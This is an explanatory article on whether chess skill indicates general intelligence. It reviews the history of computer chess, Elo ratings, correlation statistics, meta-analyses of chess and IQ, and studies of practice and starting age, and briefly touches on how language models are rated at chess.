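# Chess Performance as a Proxy for General Intelligence

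## Chess skill, general intelligence and what a correlation says

People have long taken skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence. The game has no dice or hidden cards, and the player who sees further ahead usually wins, so it seems natural to expect a strong player to be clever in other ways too. On that view, chess results can serve as a proxy for intelligence. A proxy is something measured in place of another thing that is harder to measure, and it is good to the extent that the two vary together. Psychologists have tested the idea on people for about a century. Computer scientists took it up almost as soon as they had computers, and some now give chess games and puzzles to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly to test their reasoning.

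### The chess machine and the fruit fly

The idea that chess skill reflects general intelligence is much older than the computer. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) starts with the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing automaton that the engineer Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1770. A human player hid inside, and over 84 years of exhibitions the machine beat Napoleon, among others. Audiences found it uncanny because they regarded chess as one of the highest forms of human thought.

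Early computer scientists shared that view. In 1948 Alan Turing described a game in which a judge plays chess against an unseen opponent and has to tell whether it is a person or a "paper machine", a set of written instructions that a clerk carries out by hand. Turing specified that the person should be a rather poor player. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) argues that this restriction pushes the human to rely on working through moves, which makes the human's play more like the machine's. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. He reasoned that because people generally agree that chess requires thinking, a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking.

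In 1958, while writing a chess program, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon called chess the intellectual game par excellence and wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". (Ensmenger quotes the line from a 1973 article by Simon and William Chase, but it goes back to the 1958 paper.) That expectation looked much weaker after 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, through what the Computer History Museum describes as "large amounts of calculation".

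The other famous remark from this period compares chess to *Drosophila*, the fruit fly on which geneticists did much of their early work. People often attribute it to John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, McCarthy (1989) instead credited the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who seems to have used the phrase in the mid-1960s to defend the computer time he was using for a chess match. McCarthy explained the comparison by imagining someone telling the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan to study elephants because they are far more useful than fruit flies. Morgan could have answered that a generation of flies takes two weeks to breed, and that thousands of them live in a bottle and cost little to feed.

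The two remarks make different claims for chess. If Simon and his colleagues were right, strength at chess is itself evidence of intellect. Kronrod's comparison with the fruit fly is more modest. Geneticists study the fast-breeding fly for what it teaches them about other animals. In the same way, a chess program is worth having if its methods teach something general, whatever its playing strength. McCarthy thought the field had lost sight of this. His *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review published a month after Deep Blue's win, compared computer chess to a genetics devoted since 1910 to breeding racing *Drosophila*, which would have produced some science and "very fast fruit flies".

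### The Elo rating

Chess suits this kind of research partly because it has an unusually good measure of skill. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised it, and the game's world federation adopted it in 1970. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, computed from a player's results against rated opponents. It predicts the expected score between two players, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If player A has the rating R_A and player B the rating R_B, then A's expected score is

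E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A is rated 2000 and B is rated 1800, A's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)), or about 0.76. The official table in the regulations of FIDE (2023), the world chess federation, also lists 0.76 for the stronger player and 0.24 for the weaker at a 200-point gap. Expected score differs from the chance of winning because a draw counts as half a point. A could score 76 points in 100 games with 76 wins and 24 losses, or with 52 wins and 48 draws.

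After each game, FIDE subtracts a player's expected score from the actual score and multiplies the difference by a factor, which is 20 for most established players below 2400. If B, rated 1800 with an expected score of 0.24, beats A, B gains 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 points. If B loses, B drops about 5 points. Ratings therefore drift towards the level that predicts a player's results.

Only differences in rating are meaningful, since FIDE calls the scale arbitrary. Ratings are also relative to the group of players being rated, so 1500 on a chess website may not equal 1500 on FIDE's list. As a rough guide, players above 2000 count as experts and players below 800 as beginners. The highest FIDE rating so far is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Rating differences predict results well, but not exactly. *The Elo rating system*, an article on the chess news site ChessBase, examined 836 games between players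 exactly 400 points apart. The favourites scored 88.2 percent, compared with 92 percent in FIDE's table.

### General intelligence and how tests measure it

Intelligence has no measure as direct as a game result. In 1904, Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists infer general intelligence, or g, from these correlations and define it as the factor that the scores share. It typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on any single test. The rest comes from narrower abilities, practice, luck and temporary conditions such as poor sleep.

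Under g sit several broad abilities. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, used four of them to sort the research on chess players, and their account also shows why each might matter at the board:

- Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve new problems that stored knowledge does not answer. A common test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a series of abstract patterns in which the person has to work out what comes next. In chess it may help a player to reason through the consequences of a move.
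- Acquired knowledge is what a person has learned through experience, and tests of vocabulary, comprehension and general information measure it. It may help with learning the concepts of strategy and tactics.
- Short-term memory is the ability to hold information for a little while, for example a string of digits to repeat. A player who compares several possible moves has to keep them all in mind.
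- Processing speed shows up in reaction times and in quick judgements, such as whether two strings of letters match. Its link to chess is probably indirect, through the reasoning and memory that it supports.

An IQ test combines many such tasks into one score, scaled so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around the average, is 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Full-scale IQ correlates almost perfectly with g, so researchers mostly treat it as a stand-in for g.

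Psychologists use g to summarise how scores vary together across many people who have taken many tests. With a single test-taker, there would be no correlations to summarise. The factor also depends to some degree on which tests are used, and researchers still do not know much about why the scores correlate.

### What r measures

A correlation, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures vary together. To compute it for chess and IQ, a researcher expresses each person's rating and IQ as distances above or below the average, in standard deviations, multiplies the two distances, and averages the products over everybody. If each person's two distances are equal, r is 1. If the two measures have no tendency to rise or fall together, r is 0. If one tends to fall as the other rises, r is negative.

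The square of the correlation r is the share of variance (the standard deviation squared) in one measure that the other explains. If the correlation between chess skill and IQ were 0.5, for example, chess skill would explain a quarter of the variance in IQ. With no information about a person, the best guess of their IQ is 100, and the errors in such guesses have a standard deviation of 15 points. If the person plays chess two standard deviations better than average, the best guess rises by half as many standard deviations, to 115, but the errors still have a standard deviation of 13 points. About a third of players at that level would have an IQ below 102 or above 128. A correlation of 0.5 is strong by the standards of psychology, but it leaves most of the uncertainty about any one person's IQ.

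A correlation also depends on who is in the sample, and it usually shrinks when the people in it are similar on one of the measures. This effect is called range restriction. In the invented case, suppose a researcher studies only strong players, whose skill varies half as much as in the whole population. The standard correction formula gives a correlation of about 0.28 in that group, although the relation between chess and IQ has not changed. A weak correlation among masters is therefore poor evidence on its own that intelligence no longer matters for them.

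A correlation between chess skill and intelligence does not show what causes it. The same correlation could arise because intelligent people learn chess faster, because playing chess makes people more intelligent, or because a third factor, such as a school with good teachers and a chess club, raises both.

### Engines, centipawns and language models

A chess engine is a program built only to play chess, such as Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero. It searches through possible future moves and replies before choosing a move, and it scores how good each position is in pawns. A beginner's manual counts a knight or bishop as three pawns, a rook as five and a queen as nine. Engines refine that idea and count in hundredths of a pawn, or centipawns. Centipawn loss is how much a move worsens the player's position, as scored by an engine. If the best move would have left a player half a pawn ahead and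 the move played leaves the player one pawn behind, the loss is 150 centipawns.

The same loss can matter a lot or hardly at all. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, a test of language models, therefore convert centipawns into an estimated percentage chance of winning, with a formula from the chess site Lichess:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

A move that takes a player from an equal position to three pawns behind loses 300 centipawns and cuts their winning chances from 50 percent to about 25. A move that takes a player from nine pawns ahead to six ahead also loses 300 centipawns, but cuts their winning chances only from about 96 percent to 90. Lichess labels a fall of at least 10 percentage points an inaccuracy, at least 20 a mistake and at least 30 a blunder, so the first move is a mistake and the second gets no label.

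Unlike a chess engine, a language model is trained to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, and then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Chess books and game records are a tiny part of that writing. Many recent models also produce text for themselves before they answer, in what Kolasani and colleagues call "a separate space for thinking". The word fragments in that text are called reasoning tokens, and their number roughly indicates how much work went into an answer. Because a language model writes its moves as text, it can propose illegal ones, which a working engine never does. The illegal-move rate is the share of its proposed moves that are illegal.

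Language models can have Elo ratings too. Kolasani and colleagues had them play a chess engine at several settings of known strength, then looked for the rating at which each model's expected total score under the Elo formula equalled its actual total.

### Three questions that people run together

People who say that chess measures intelligence may mean that better players are more intelligent on average. This is a claim about groups, and any reliably positive correlation makes it true, even one far too small to be useful in practice. Whether people who play chess are more intelligent than people who don't is a separate question. The members of a chess club might be more intelligent than their neighbours even if ratings within the club were unrelated to intelligence.

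Or the person may mean that a rating shows how intelligent its holder is, as an employer might who is impressed by a 2200 on a job application. This claim requires a much stronger correlation. If both measures follow bell curves and r is 0.5, then out of two people picked at random, the better chess player has the higher IQ two times in three. At 0.24, the average that Burgoyne and colleagues found across studies of players, the odds are about 58 in 100, and knowing the rating reduces the likely error in guessing an IQ only from 15 points to 14.6. A rating can therefore be close to useless for judging an individual's intelligence even when the claim about averages is true.

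Studies of people cannot settle whether a machine's chess strength is evidence of its other abilities. A person who is good at chess also has the other abilities of a human brain, and g reflects how those abilities vary together in our species. A machine may lack the others entirely. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person, but that is not evidence that it has a large vocabulary. In his 1989 talk, McCarthy gave the example of MYCIN, a medical program that was proficient at diagnosing bacterial infections but had no representation of what a bacterium, a doctor or a hospital is. Chess, he wrote in a passage reproduced on the Chess Programming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* page, "requires certain intellectual mechanisms and not others", and the programs of his day used computation to make up for the mechanisms they lacked.

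Chess engines are easy to judge because they are designed only to play chess. Language models are harder because a single model can play chess, write code and answer questions about law, so models that play chess better might also do the other tasks better. To find out, researchers have to compute the correlation across models instead of relying on the one found in people.

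## Correlation studies of chess players

Psychologists have been testing chess players since the 1890s, and their results have rarely agreed. In 1927, Djakow, Petrowski and Rudik tested the general intelligence and visual memory of eight grandmasters, some of them world champions, and found that they did no better than adults who did not play. A 1992 study of Belgian children who played in tournaments found an average IQ of 121. Anders Ericsson, a psychologist known for arguing that expertise comes from long, deliberate practice, wrote with two colleagues in 2007 that IQ is unrelated to how well experts perform in several fields, including chess. That same year, one research team reported a correlation of 0.35 between IQ and chess rating, and another reported −0.51.

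Many of these studies tested only 20 or 30 people, which makes their correlations very unreliable. Burgoyne and colleagues therefore combined the studies' results in a meta-analysis, giving more weight to the larger studies.

### The pooled correlation

Burgoyne and colleagues searched 2,287 articles for studies that had measured both chess skill and some mental ability in the same people, and found only 19. These studies included 1,779 people in 26 separate groups and produced 82 correlations, 79 percent of them positive. The pooled correlation with chess skill was 0.24 for fluid reasoning, 0.22 for acquired knowledge, 0.25 for short-term memory and 0.24 for processing speed. The average of the four was 0.24, with a 95 percent interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) from 0.19 to 0.28.

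Two years later, Burgoyne and colleagues published a correction. Several studies had given the same players multiple tests, so the resulting correlations were not independent, and the team had misapplied the formula that adjusts for this. With the correct formula, the average correlation fell to 0.22. The correlations with fluid reasoning and short-term memory remained statistically significant. Those with acquired knowledge and processing speed did not, meaning that the data could not rule out a true value of zero.

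Squaring 0.24 gives 0.058, so mental ability explains about 6 percent of the variance in chess skill. In IQ points, a player who is one standard deviation stronger than another should score 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points higher on average. The 58-in-100 chance that the stronger of two players also has the higher IQ comes from the formula

½ + arcsin(r)/π

which assumes that the two measures are jointly normal. With the corrected value of 0.22, the figures are 3.3 points and 57 percent.

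Even a large rating gap only modestly changes the odds that the stronger player has the higher IQ. FIDE's table gives a player rated 400 points above an opponent an expected score of 0.92. If ratings have a standard deviation of 200, that player's expected IQ advantage is only 7.2 points, and the player has the higher IQ about 64 percent of the time. These calculations treat the average correlation between chess skill and four cognitive abilities as a correlation with IQ. Burgoyne and colleagues regard that as a fair approximation, but results from studies that used a full IQ test are much less consistent.

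### Numbers, words and shapes

Burgoyne and colleagues also sorted the tests by content. Numerical ability correlated most strongly with chess skill, at 0.35, followed by verbal ability at 0.19 and visuospatial ability at 0.13. Visuospatial ability covers tasks such as copying patterns or mentally rotating shapes.

The low visuospatial figure is surprising because chess players have to picture positions that are not yet on the board. An earlier study, *The general intelligence and spatial abilities of gifted young Belgian chess players* (Frydman and Lynn, 1992), tested 33 tournament players aged 8 to 13. They averaged 109 on the verbal half of a children's IQ test and 129 on the "performance" half, which includes puzzles with blocks and pictures. Frydman and Lynn concluded, in line with the common view, that a high standard of chess requires high spatial ability.

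*Does Chess Need Intelligence?* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2007) raised two problems with Frydman and Lynn's conclusion. Several of the performance subtests do not measure spatial ability, and most depend heavily on speed. Frydman and Lynn also did not publish the separate subtest scores, so nobody can check which subtests produced the high average. In the pooled data, the visuospatial correlation was 0.24 among young players and 0.03 among adults. The adult correlation should be higher if picturing the board in the ordinary spatial sense were what separates strong adult players from weak ones.

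The numerical correlation of 0.35 also needs care, because seven of the 15 correlations behind it come from three studies of chess and mathematics that Giovanni Sala, the co-first author of the meta-analysis, ran with other colleagues. Judging by the width of their intervals, these studies supplied more than half of the meta-analysis's participants. They tested school pupils on chess problems and mathematical problems, so a good part of the 0.35 reflects the tendency of pupils who do well on one kind of problem sheet to do well on another. The 2007 study by Roland Grabner, Elsbeth Stern and Aljoscha Neubauer does provide some support among adults, with correlations of 0.38, 0.39 and 0.45 between numerical ability and chess rating.

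### Two studies of IQ and chess rating

Only six correlations in the meta-analysis involve a full-scale IQ score: −0.51, −0.07, 0.01, 0.29, 0.35 and 0.47. Their pooled value is 0.10, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.38, which is no evidence of a link. Without the −0.51, the pooled value rises to 0.24 and becomes significant. A result should not be dropped merely because it lowers the average, so whether to exclude this one depends on whether there was something unusual about the group it came from.

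Grabner, Stern and Neubauer tested 90 adult tournament players and found a correlation of 0.35 between IQ and chess rating. The players' ratings ran from 1311, an ordinary club player, to 2387, around master strength. This is the best single study of adults in the set because it is fairly large and covers a wide range of skill. The confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.16 to 0.52. A correlation of 0.35 means that IQ explains about 12 percent of the variance in rating, and that the stronger of two players has the higher IQ about 61 percent of the time. Playing experience predicted rating better than intelligence did.

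The correlation of −0.51 comes from Bilalić and colleagues, who studied 57 children at school chess clubs in Oxfordshire. The children were about 11 years old on average and had been playing for about four years. They took four subtests of a standard children's IQ test and three chess tasks. The main task was a 55-item test of rules and puzzles, and its scores agreed closely with the coaches' rankings. Bilalić and colleagues also asked the children how much they had played, checked the answers with parents, and had them keep diaries for about half a year.

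Across all 57 children, IQ and chess test scores correlated at 0.55, one of the highest figures in this literature. IQ still predicted the chess scores after controlling for practice, though much less strongly.

The result was different among the 23 boys who regularly played in competitions. Their IQs and ratings correlated at −0.51, meaning that the boys with lower IQs tended to be better players. The group had an average IQ of 133, against 114 for the other children, and an average rating of 1603, which is above that of a typical rated adult.

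Bilalić and colleagues attribute the negative correlation between IQ and rating among the 23 competitive boys (r = −0.51) to practice. More intelligent children tended to have practised more in the full sample (r = 0.44) but less in this group (r = −0.44), where practice correlated with rating at 0.69. If practice were the only connection between IQ and rating, the expected correlation would be −0.44 × 0.69, or about −0.30, which is more than half of the observed −0.51. Controlling for practice leaves a partial correlation of about −0.32, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 23 boys.

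Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the more intelligent competitors practised less because they needed fewer hours than children with ordinary IQs to reach the same level. Some of the best players in the group had IQs below 116. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because choosing only strong players weakens a positive correlation between IQ and skill but does not by itself make it negative. The researchers picked these boys because they competed regularly, and a boy who keeps entering tournaments without a great natural advantage is probably unusually keen.

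The negative correlation between IQ and rating in the elite group also needs caution because the sample was only 23 boys, and the confidence interval runs from −0.75 to −0.14. The result depends on the measure of chess skill, too. The boys' chess test scores correlated with their ratings at 0.77, so both evidently measure chess skill, but the correlation between IQ and the chess test was only −0.21, which was not significant. It is defensible to conclude that IQ did not distinguish stronger from weaker players in this group, but the results are weak evidence that a high IQ is a handicap.

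### Whether the correlation is weaker than it should be

People who expect chess skill to be a good sign of intelligence can argue that the correlation of 0.24 is too low because of how researchers collected the data. There are standard ways to check this.

One possible cause is range restriction. Among the ranked players in the fluid-reasoning studies, meaning those with an official rating, the average standard deviation was 148 rating points. The rating system assumes 200. The usual correction multiplies the correlation by the ratio of the two spreads, u, and divides by a term that keeps the result below 1:

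corrected r = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

The correlation between chess performance and intelligence was 0.14 in ranked samples and 0.32 in unranked samples. Correcting the ranked figure for range restriction, with a standard deviation ratio of 200/148 (1.35), raises it to about 0.19, which closes less than a third of the gap.

Closing the whole gap would take a standard deviation of about 350 points. That is not absurd if the population includes everybody who knows the rules, because Elo's figure of 200 describes rated players, and casual players vary more. But the formula assumes that the link between intelligence and chess is equally steep at every level of skill. Researchers disagree about whether it flattens out among strong players, so stretching the correction that far would presuppose one side of that dispute.

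Range restriction could also weaken the measured correlation between intelligence and chess skill. In Michigan State University's *Study links intelligence and chess skill* (2016), Burgoyne compared strong chess players to the world's best basketball players. Height matters in basketball, but it has almost no correlation with points scored among those players because they are all tall. Similarly, strong chess players may all be bright.

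The comparison is a good illustration of the principle, but the data in the meta-analysis do not fit it very well. In the five studies that reported full-scale IQ, the players averaged 120.5, which is certainly bright. Their standard deviation, however, was 14.8, almost the same as the 15 of the general population. It is the spread that matters for a correlation, and the chess players' IQs were about as spread out as everybody else's. (The average could hide a narrower spread among the very strongest players. In the elite boys' group it was 12.)

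Measurement error also lowers correlations, because a player's rating and IQ score both vary a little from one occasion to the next. Researchers correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where 1 means perfectly consistent. Burgoyne and colleagues assumed a reliability of 0.90 for both, which raises the full-scale IQ correlation only from 0.10 to 0.11. The same correction raises 0.24 to 0.27, and even reliabilities as low as 0.80 would raise it only to 0.30.

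With both corrections, the correlation for ranked players is about 0.21. *Checking the "Academic Selection" argument* (Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1984 review that put the correlation between general intelligence and job performance at 0.53. That figure already includes corrections of this kind, so it can be compared with the corrected chess figures. On those numbers, job performance is a better guide to general intelligence than chess performance.

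Small samples make individual studies unreliable, but they don't push the average in one direction. If the true correlation is 0.24, a study of 25 players will fail to find a significant result about four times in five. Several of the best-known null results come from groups of about that size, and we would expect such results if the correlation were weak but real. This largely explains how Ericsson could see no correlation in the literature.

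Selective publication usually pushes published correlations upwards, because positive results are easier to publish. Burgoyne and colleagues tested for it with a method that looks for lopsidedness in the results and estimates how many studies are missing. For fluid reasoning, studies with larger correlations appeared to be missing, the opposite of the usual pattern. For short-term memory, processing speed and full-scale IQ, a few studies with smaller correlations appeared to be missing. They concluded that there was little sign of systematic suppression.

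### Age, rank and the kind of test

The pooled correlation with fluid reasoning differs a great deal from one kind of sample to another:

| Players | Correlation with fluid reasoning | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Under 18 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.38 |
| Adults | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.22 |
| Unranked | 0.32 | 0.27 to 0.38 |
| Ranked | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.25 |
| Ranked, under 18 | 0.27 | −0.04 to 0.53 |
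| Ranked, average rating below 2000 | 0.10 | −0.04 to 0.23 |
| Ranked, average rating 2000 or more | −0.10 | −0.34 to 0.14 |

The obvious interpretation is that intelligence matters for beginners but stops mattering for experts. Ericsson had predicted this, arguing that practice builds mechanisms specific to the game, which gradually take over from general ability. Zach Hambrick, one of Burgoyne's co-authors, similarly suggested in the Michigan State University announcement that a genius may become a good player quickly, but an average person may get round the limits of their ability by practising longer. He did not think this would hold in every field, as he had earlier found that working memory still predicted how well highly practised pianists could sight-read.

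The table can't establish any of this, because the samples differ in several ways that overlap. Every adult in the fluid-reasoning studies was ranked, while most of the young players were not. Researchers measured chess skill by rating in the ranked samples and by a chess test in the unranked ones, except in one study that used a tournament. The gap between 0.32 and 0.11 could therefore come from age, from the difference between novices and club players, or from how skill was measured.

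The type of chess measure is a plausible explanation for differences in the correlations. A chess test resembles an intelligence test, since in both a child solves a series of timed problems in a quiet room. A rating depends on months of real games, including how well the player knows the openings and copes with losing. Children who are good at taking tests would have an advantage on the chess test that has little to do with chess.

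One comparison in the table holds the measure constant. Among ranked players, the correlation was 0.27 for young players and 0.11 for adults. This fits the idea that age matters, but the interval for the young players is so wide that the difference was not significant. Neither was the difference between groups with average ratings above and below 2000. The data are compatible with a link that disappears at expert level, but also with one that stays about the same and is hard to detect.

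The most relevant later study, *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development throughout the life span* (Vaci, Edelsbrunner and colleagues, 2019), analysed the records of 90 players over time. They are probably the same players as in Grabner's 2007 study, with many years of results added, because that study also had 90 players and Grabner, Stern and Neubauer co-authored the later one. According to Inverse, the more intelligent players gained more from practice.

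The result from these 90 players is a problem for the idea that practice replaces ability. If that idea were right, the gap between more and less intelligent players should shrink with practice, whereas it should grow if intelligent players get more out of each hour. Grabner told the University of Graz that numerical intelligence was the biggest help, that general visual-spatial thinking "hardly plays a role", and that the numerical advantage lasts into old age. He added that it is no substitute for practice. The study covers only one group, which had apparently already produced a higher correlation than the average study, so other researchers would need to repeat the result with different players before it could count against the whole of the earlier literature.

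### Players and people who do not play

All the correlations above compare chess players with one another. Sala and colleagues instead examined whether chess players are more intelligent than people who do not play. They were responding to Ericsson's argument that scientists have high IQs partly because universities use test scores to decide who gets the training. Chess clubs have no entrance exam, so if players outscored non-players, admission tests could not be the reason.

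Sala and colleagues found seven studies, with 485 people in total, that compared chess players with non-players. On average the players scored 0.49 standard deviations higher, with an interval from 0.26 to 0.72. That would be about 7 points on an IQ scale, and a randomly chosen player would outscore a randomly chosen non-player about 64 percent of the time. The conversion to IQ points is only approximate because the tests varied a good deal. They included abstract patterns, digit spans, a planning puzzle with coloured balls and a test of attention.

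The size of the advantage depends on one study from 1987, which compared 27 titled players with 88 other adults without controlling for education. When Sala and colleagues excluded that study, the difference fell to 0.38 standard deviations, or just under 6 IQ points. Most of their checks for selective publication gave values between 0.30 and 0.49. Two stricter checks gave estimates too uncertain to rule out zero, as expected with only seven studies.

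The difference of 0.49 standard deviations between players and non-players is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24 if the two groups are the same size. The correlation between intelligence and skill among players is also about 0.24, but the two figures need not match. Intelligent people might be more likely to take up chess but then improve only through practice, or chess might attract people of all abilities, with the more intelligent ones improving more. Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet reviewed the earlier research in 2011 and concluded that people with higher mental ability are more attracted to chess and that ability helps them improve, especially when they are young or new to the game.

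The 7-point difference is much smaller than the 20 points by which the players in the 2016 data exceeded the general average of 100, but the two figures use different comparison groups. The IQ of 120.5 compares the players with the people on whom the publisher standardised the test, often years earlier. Six of the seven studies that Sala and colleagues used compared players with people of similar age and education. Educated people score above 100 on average, so matching on education removes some of the gap. One of the six studies also matched the two groups on general intelligence, which was bound to hide part of any difference.

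Old norms also inflate the larger figure. Average scores on IQ tests have risen from one generation to the next, so a child who takes a test many years after its norms were set gets too high a score. Bilalić and colleagues point out that their Oxfordshire children, who had an average IQ of about 122, took a test whose British norms were more than ten years old. Nobody had tested the other pupils at the same schools, who might also have scored well above 100 if the schools were good. The matched comparison gives the better estimate of the difference between players and other people, perhaps 5 to 7 points.

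Even that difference does not show whether the players were brighter before they learned chess or became brighter by playing it. Sala and colleagues say their data cannot settle the question because the people in these studies chose for themselves whether to play. Answering it requires an experiment in which researchers decide who learns chess.

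## Studying chess and playing it

Chess players get better by studying the game and by playing it. Psychologists disagree about how much each activity contributes, and about whether enough practice can make up for a lack of general ability. Both disputes affect how well chess performance indicates general intelligence. If most of the difference between two players' ratings comes from years of lessons and reading, the ratings are poor evidence of which player would learn something else faster.

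### What each activity trains

Study means working through positions, openings and past games with time to think and feedback from a coach, an engine or the notes in a book. It lets a player return to a weakness as often as necessary. For example, a player might set up an ending with only kings, rooks and pawns, try to win it, look up the correct method, and repeat the exercise until the method is familiar.

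During a game, a player has to notice what matters in a new position that nobody has labelled as a puzzle, work out how the opponent might reply, and choose a move before time runs out. Feedback is slow and vague, because a player who loses after four hours cannot tell from the result which move caused the loss. Much of the learning comes afterwards, when the two opponents go over the game together. Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, point out that stronger opponents pass on valuable information in these sessions.

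Studying chess seems to work largely by storing patterns in memory. Sala and Gobet (2017) report in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that expert players know tens of thousands of "chunks", or meaningful arrangements of pieces. In an experiment described by Petrova (2026) in *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players*, novices also relied heavily on recognising familiar arrangements, and they handled positions from real games quite differently from random ones. Knowledge of chess does not always lead to good moves, though. Some language models have absorbed a great deal of chess writing but play badly.

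*The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) made the distinction between study and play important to psychologists. It uses the term "deliberate practice" for activities designed to improve performance, which take effort, are usually not enjoyable, and which nobody can keep up for more than a few hours a day. The paper attributes differences in skill, even among elite performers, mainly to how much deliberate practice people have done. In chess, serious solitary study fits the definition best, and tournament games fit it poorly.

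### Serious study against tournament play

*The role of deliberate practice in chess expertise* (Charness, Tuffiash and colleagues, 2005) is the main test of that idea in chess. Two samples of tournament players (229 and 180 people) estimated how much time they had spent on various chess activities over their lives. In both samples, hours of serious solitary study predicted rating better than tournament play or formal lessons did. Grandmasters had spent about 5,000 hours studying alone in their first ten years of serious chess, nearly five times as many as intermediate players. All the activities together explained about 40 percent of the variance in ratings, although Gobet and Campitelli give separate figures of 39 and 28 percent for the two samples.

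Burgoyne, Nye and colleagues (2019), including Neil Charness, reanalyzed the raw data in *The Impact of Domain-Specific Experience on Chess Skill*. They combined the samples and kept the 377 players whose peak rating was on record. A typical player had studied for about 2,600 hours and played in tournaments for about 2,800 hours before reaching that peak. Study time correlated with peak rating at 0.58, and tournament time at 0.43.

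Squaring those figures gives 34 percent of the variance for study and 18 percent for tournament play, but the two shares overlap. People who studied a lot also played a lot (r = 0.60), so part of what each activity explains is the same. The standard formula for two predictors allows for this:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of study and play with rating, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Together, study and play explain 35 percent of the variance in rating. Study adds about 16 percentage points to what tournament play explains, while tournament play adds about one point to what study explains. The other 17 or so points are shared and cannot be divided between the two using these data. Burgoyne and colleagues also included private and group lessons in their calculation. Study and lessons explained 41.5 percent of the variance,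 and adding tournament play raised the total by only 0.6 points.

This is good evidence that study matters among people who already compete. Everyone in the sample played in tournaments, so the data do not show that playing games is a waste of time. Someone who only read chess books might never learn to use a clock, for example. Tournament time did help predict peak ratings for players under 44, but not for older players.

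The number of chess books a player owned predicted peak rating as well as study time did (0.58 for both). Owning a book doesn't in itself improve a player's chess, so the count probably reflects commitment, money and unrecorded reading. Study hours may not be a pure cause of higher ratings either.

### Practice alone and with others in Argentina

Gobet and Campitelli found a different balance. They surveyed 104 players in Buenos Aires, from weak amateurs to three grandmasters, with national ratings from 1490 to 2473. For each year of their chess careers, players reported how many hours a week they studied alone and how many they studied or practiced with others, including tournament games. Gobet and Campitelli multiplied the weekly hours by 52 and added up the years.

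They then ran the analysis with eight predictors that Charness and two other colleagues had used in an earlier study in 1996. In that study the eight explained 55 percent of the variance in ratings. In Argentina they explained 34 percent, and the significant ones were practice with others and having had a coach. An equation with only those two predictors fitted about as well:

rating = 946 + 243 × log₁₀(hours of practice with others) + 168 if the player had ever had a coach

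A player with 1,000 hours and no coach has a predicted rating of 1675. With 10,000 hours the prediction rises to 1918, and with a coach as well it rises to 2086. Because the formula uses a logarithm, each further gain takes more hours. Going from 1,000 hours to 2,000 adds 73 points, and so does going from 10,000 to 20,000.

The conflict with Charness is smaller than it looks. "Practice with others" includes joint analysis as well as games, so it measures more than play. Also, the correlations of rating with solitary and shared practice did not differ significantly in the Argentine data.

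Old rating lists allowed Gobet and Campitelli to find when 34 of the players had first reached 2200, the usual threshold for a master, and to add up their hours until then:

| Practice before reaching 2200 | Average hours | Fewest | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4,325 | 728 | 16,120 |
| With others | 6,727 | 1,612 | 14,196 |
| Total | 11,053 | 3,016 | 23,608 |

The average practice time is close to the 10,000 hours that Simon and Chase proposed in 1973 as the minimum for a master. However, one player needed eight times as much practice as another to reach the same rating, and some players had practiced for more than 25,000 hours without reaching it. Long practice appears to be necessary for mastery but is clearly not sufficient.

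*It Takes More Than Practice and Experience*, a paper in the *Journal of Expertise*, describes an exceptional young player who spent little time studying alone. One case cannot refute a claim about averages, but this one is further evidence against the idea that studying alone is the main reason some players are better than others.

### The age at which players start

Players who start young also tend to have higher ratings. In the Argentine sample, about one in four players who took up chess seriously by age 12 became an international master or grandmaster, compared with one in 55 of those who began later.

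Extra hours of practice do not explain why early starters have an advantage, although Ericsson's theory attributes it to their having more years to practise. Gobet and Campitelli found a correlation of −0.37 between rating and the age of getting serious, and it was −0.40 after they controlled for total hours. Four people who had started after the age of 30 strengthened the result; without them, the controlled correlation was −0.23. In Burgoyne and colleagues' reanalysis, starting age still predicted peak rating after they allowed for experience and lessons, but the effect was modest, at −0.15 on a scale much like that of a correlation.

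Gobet and Campitelli suggest that children pick up patterns more easily. As they predicted, starting age correlated more strongly with ratings in speed chess, where players have little time to calculate and must rely on recognizing patterns. Another explanation is that children who start early often have parents who play and teach them at home, which a questionnaire about formal lessons does not cover.

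*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth et al., 2025) reviews the careers of top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players. Scientific American's *Here's how much practice you need to become the best* reports its finding that the most promising children rarely became the best adults. A high rating at age ten may therefore be a poor predictor even of later chess performance.

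### What recalled hours cannot show

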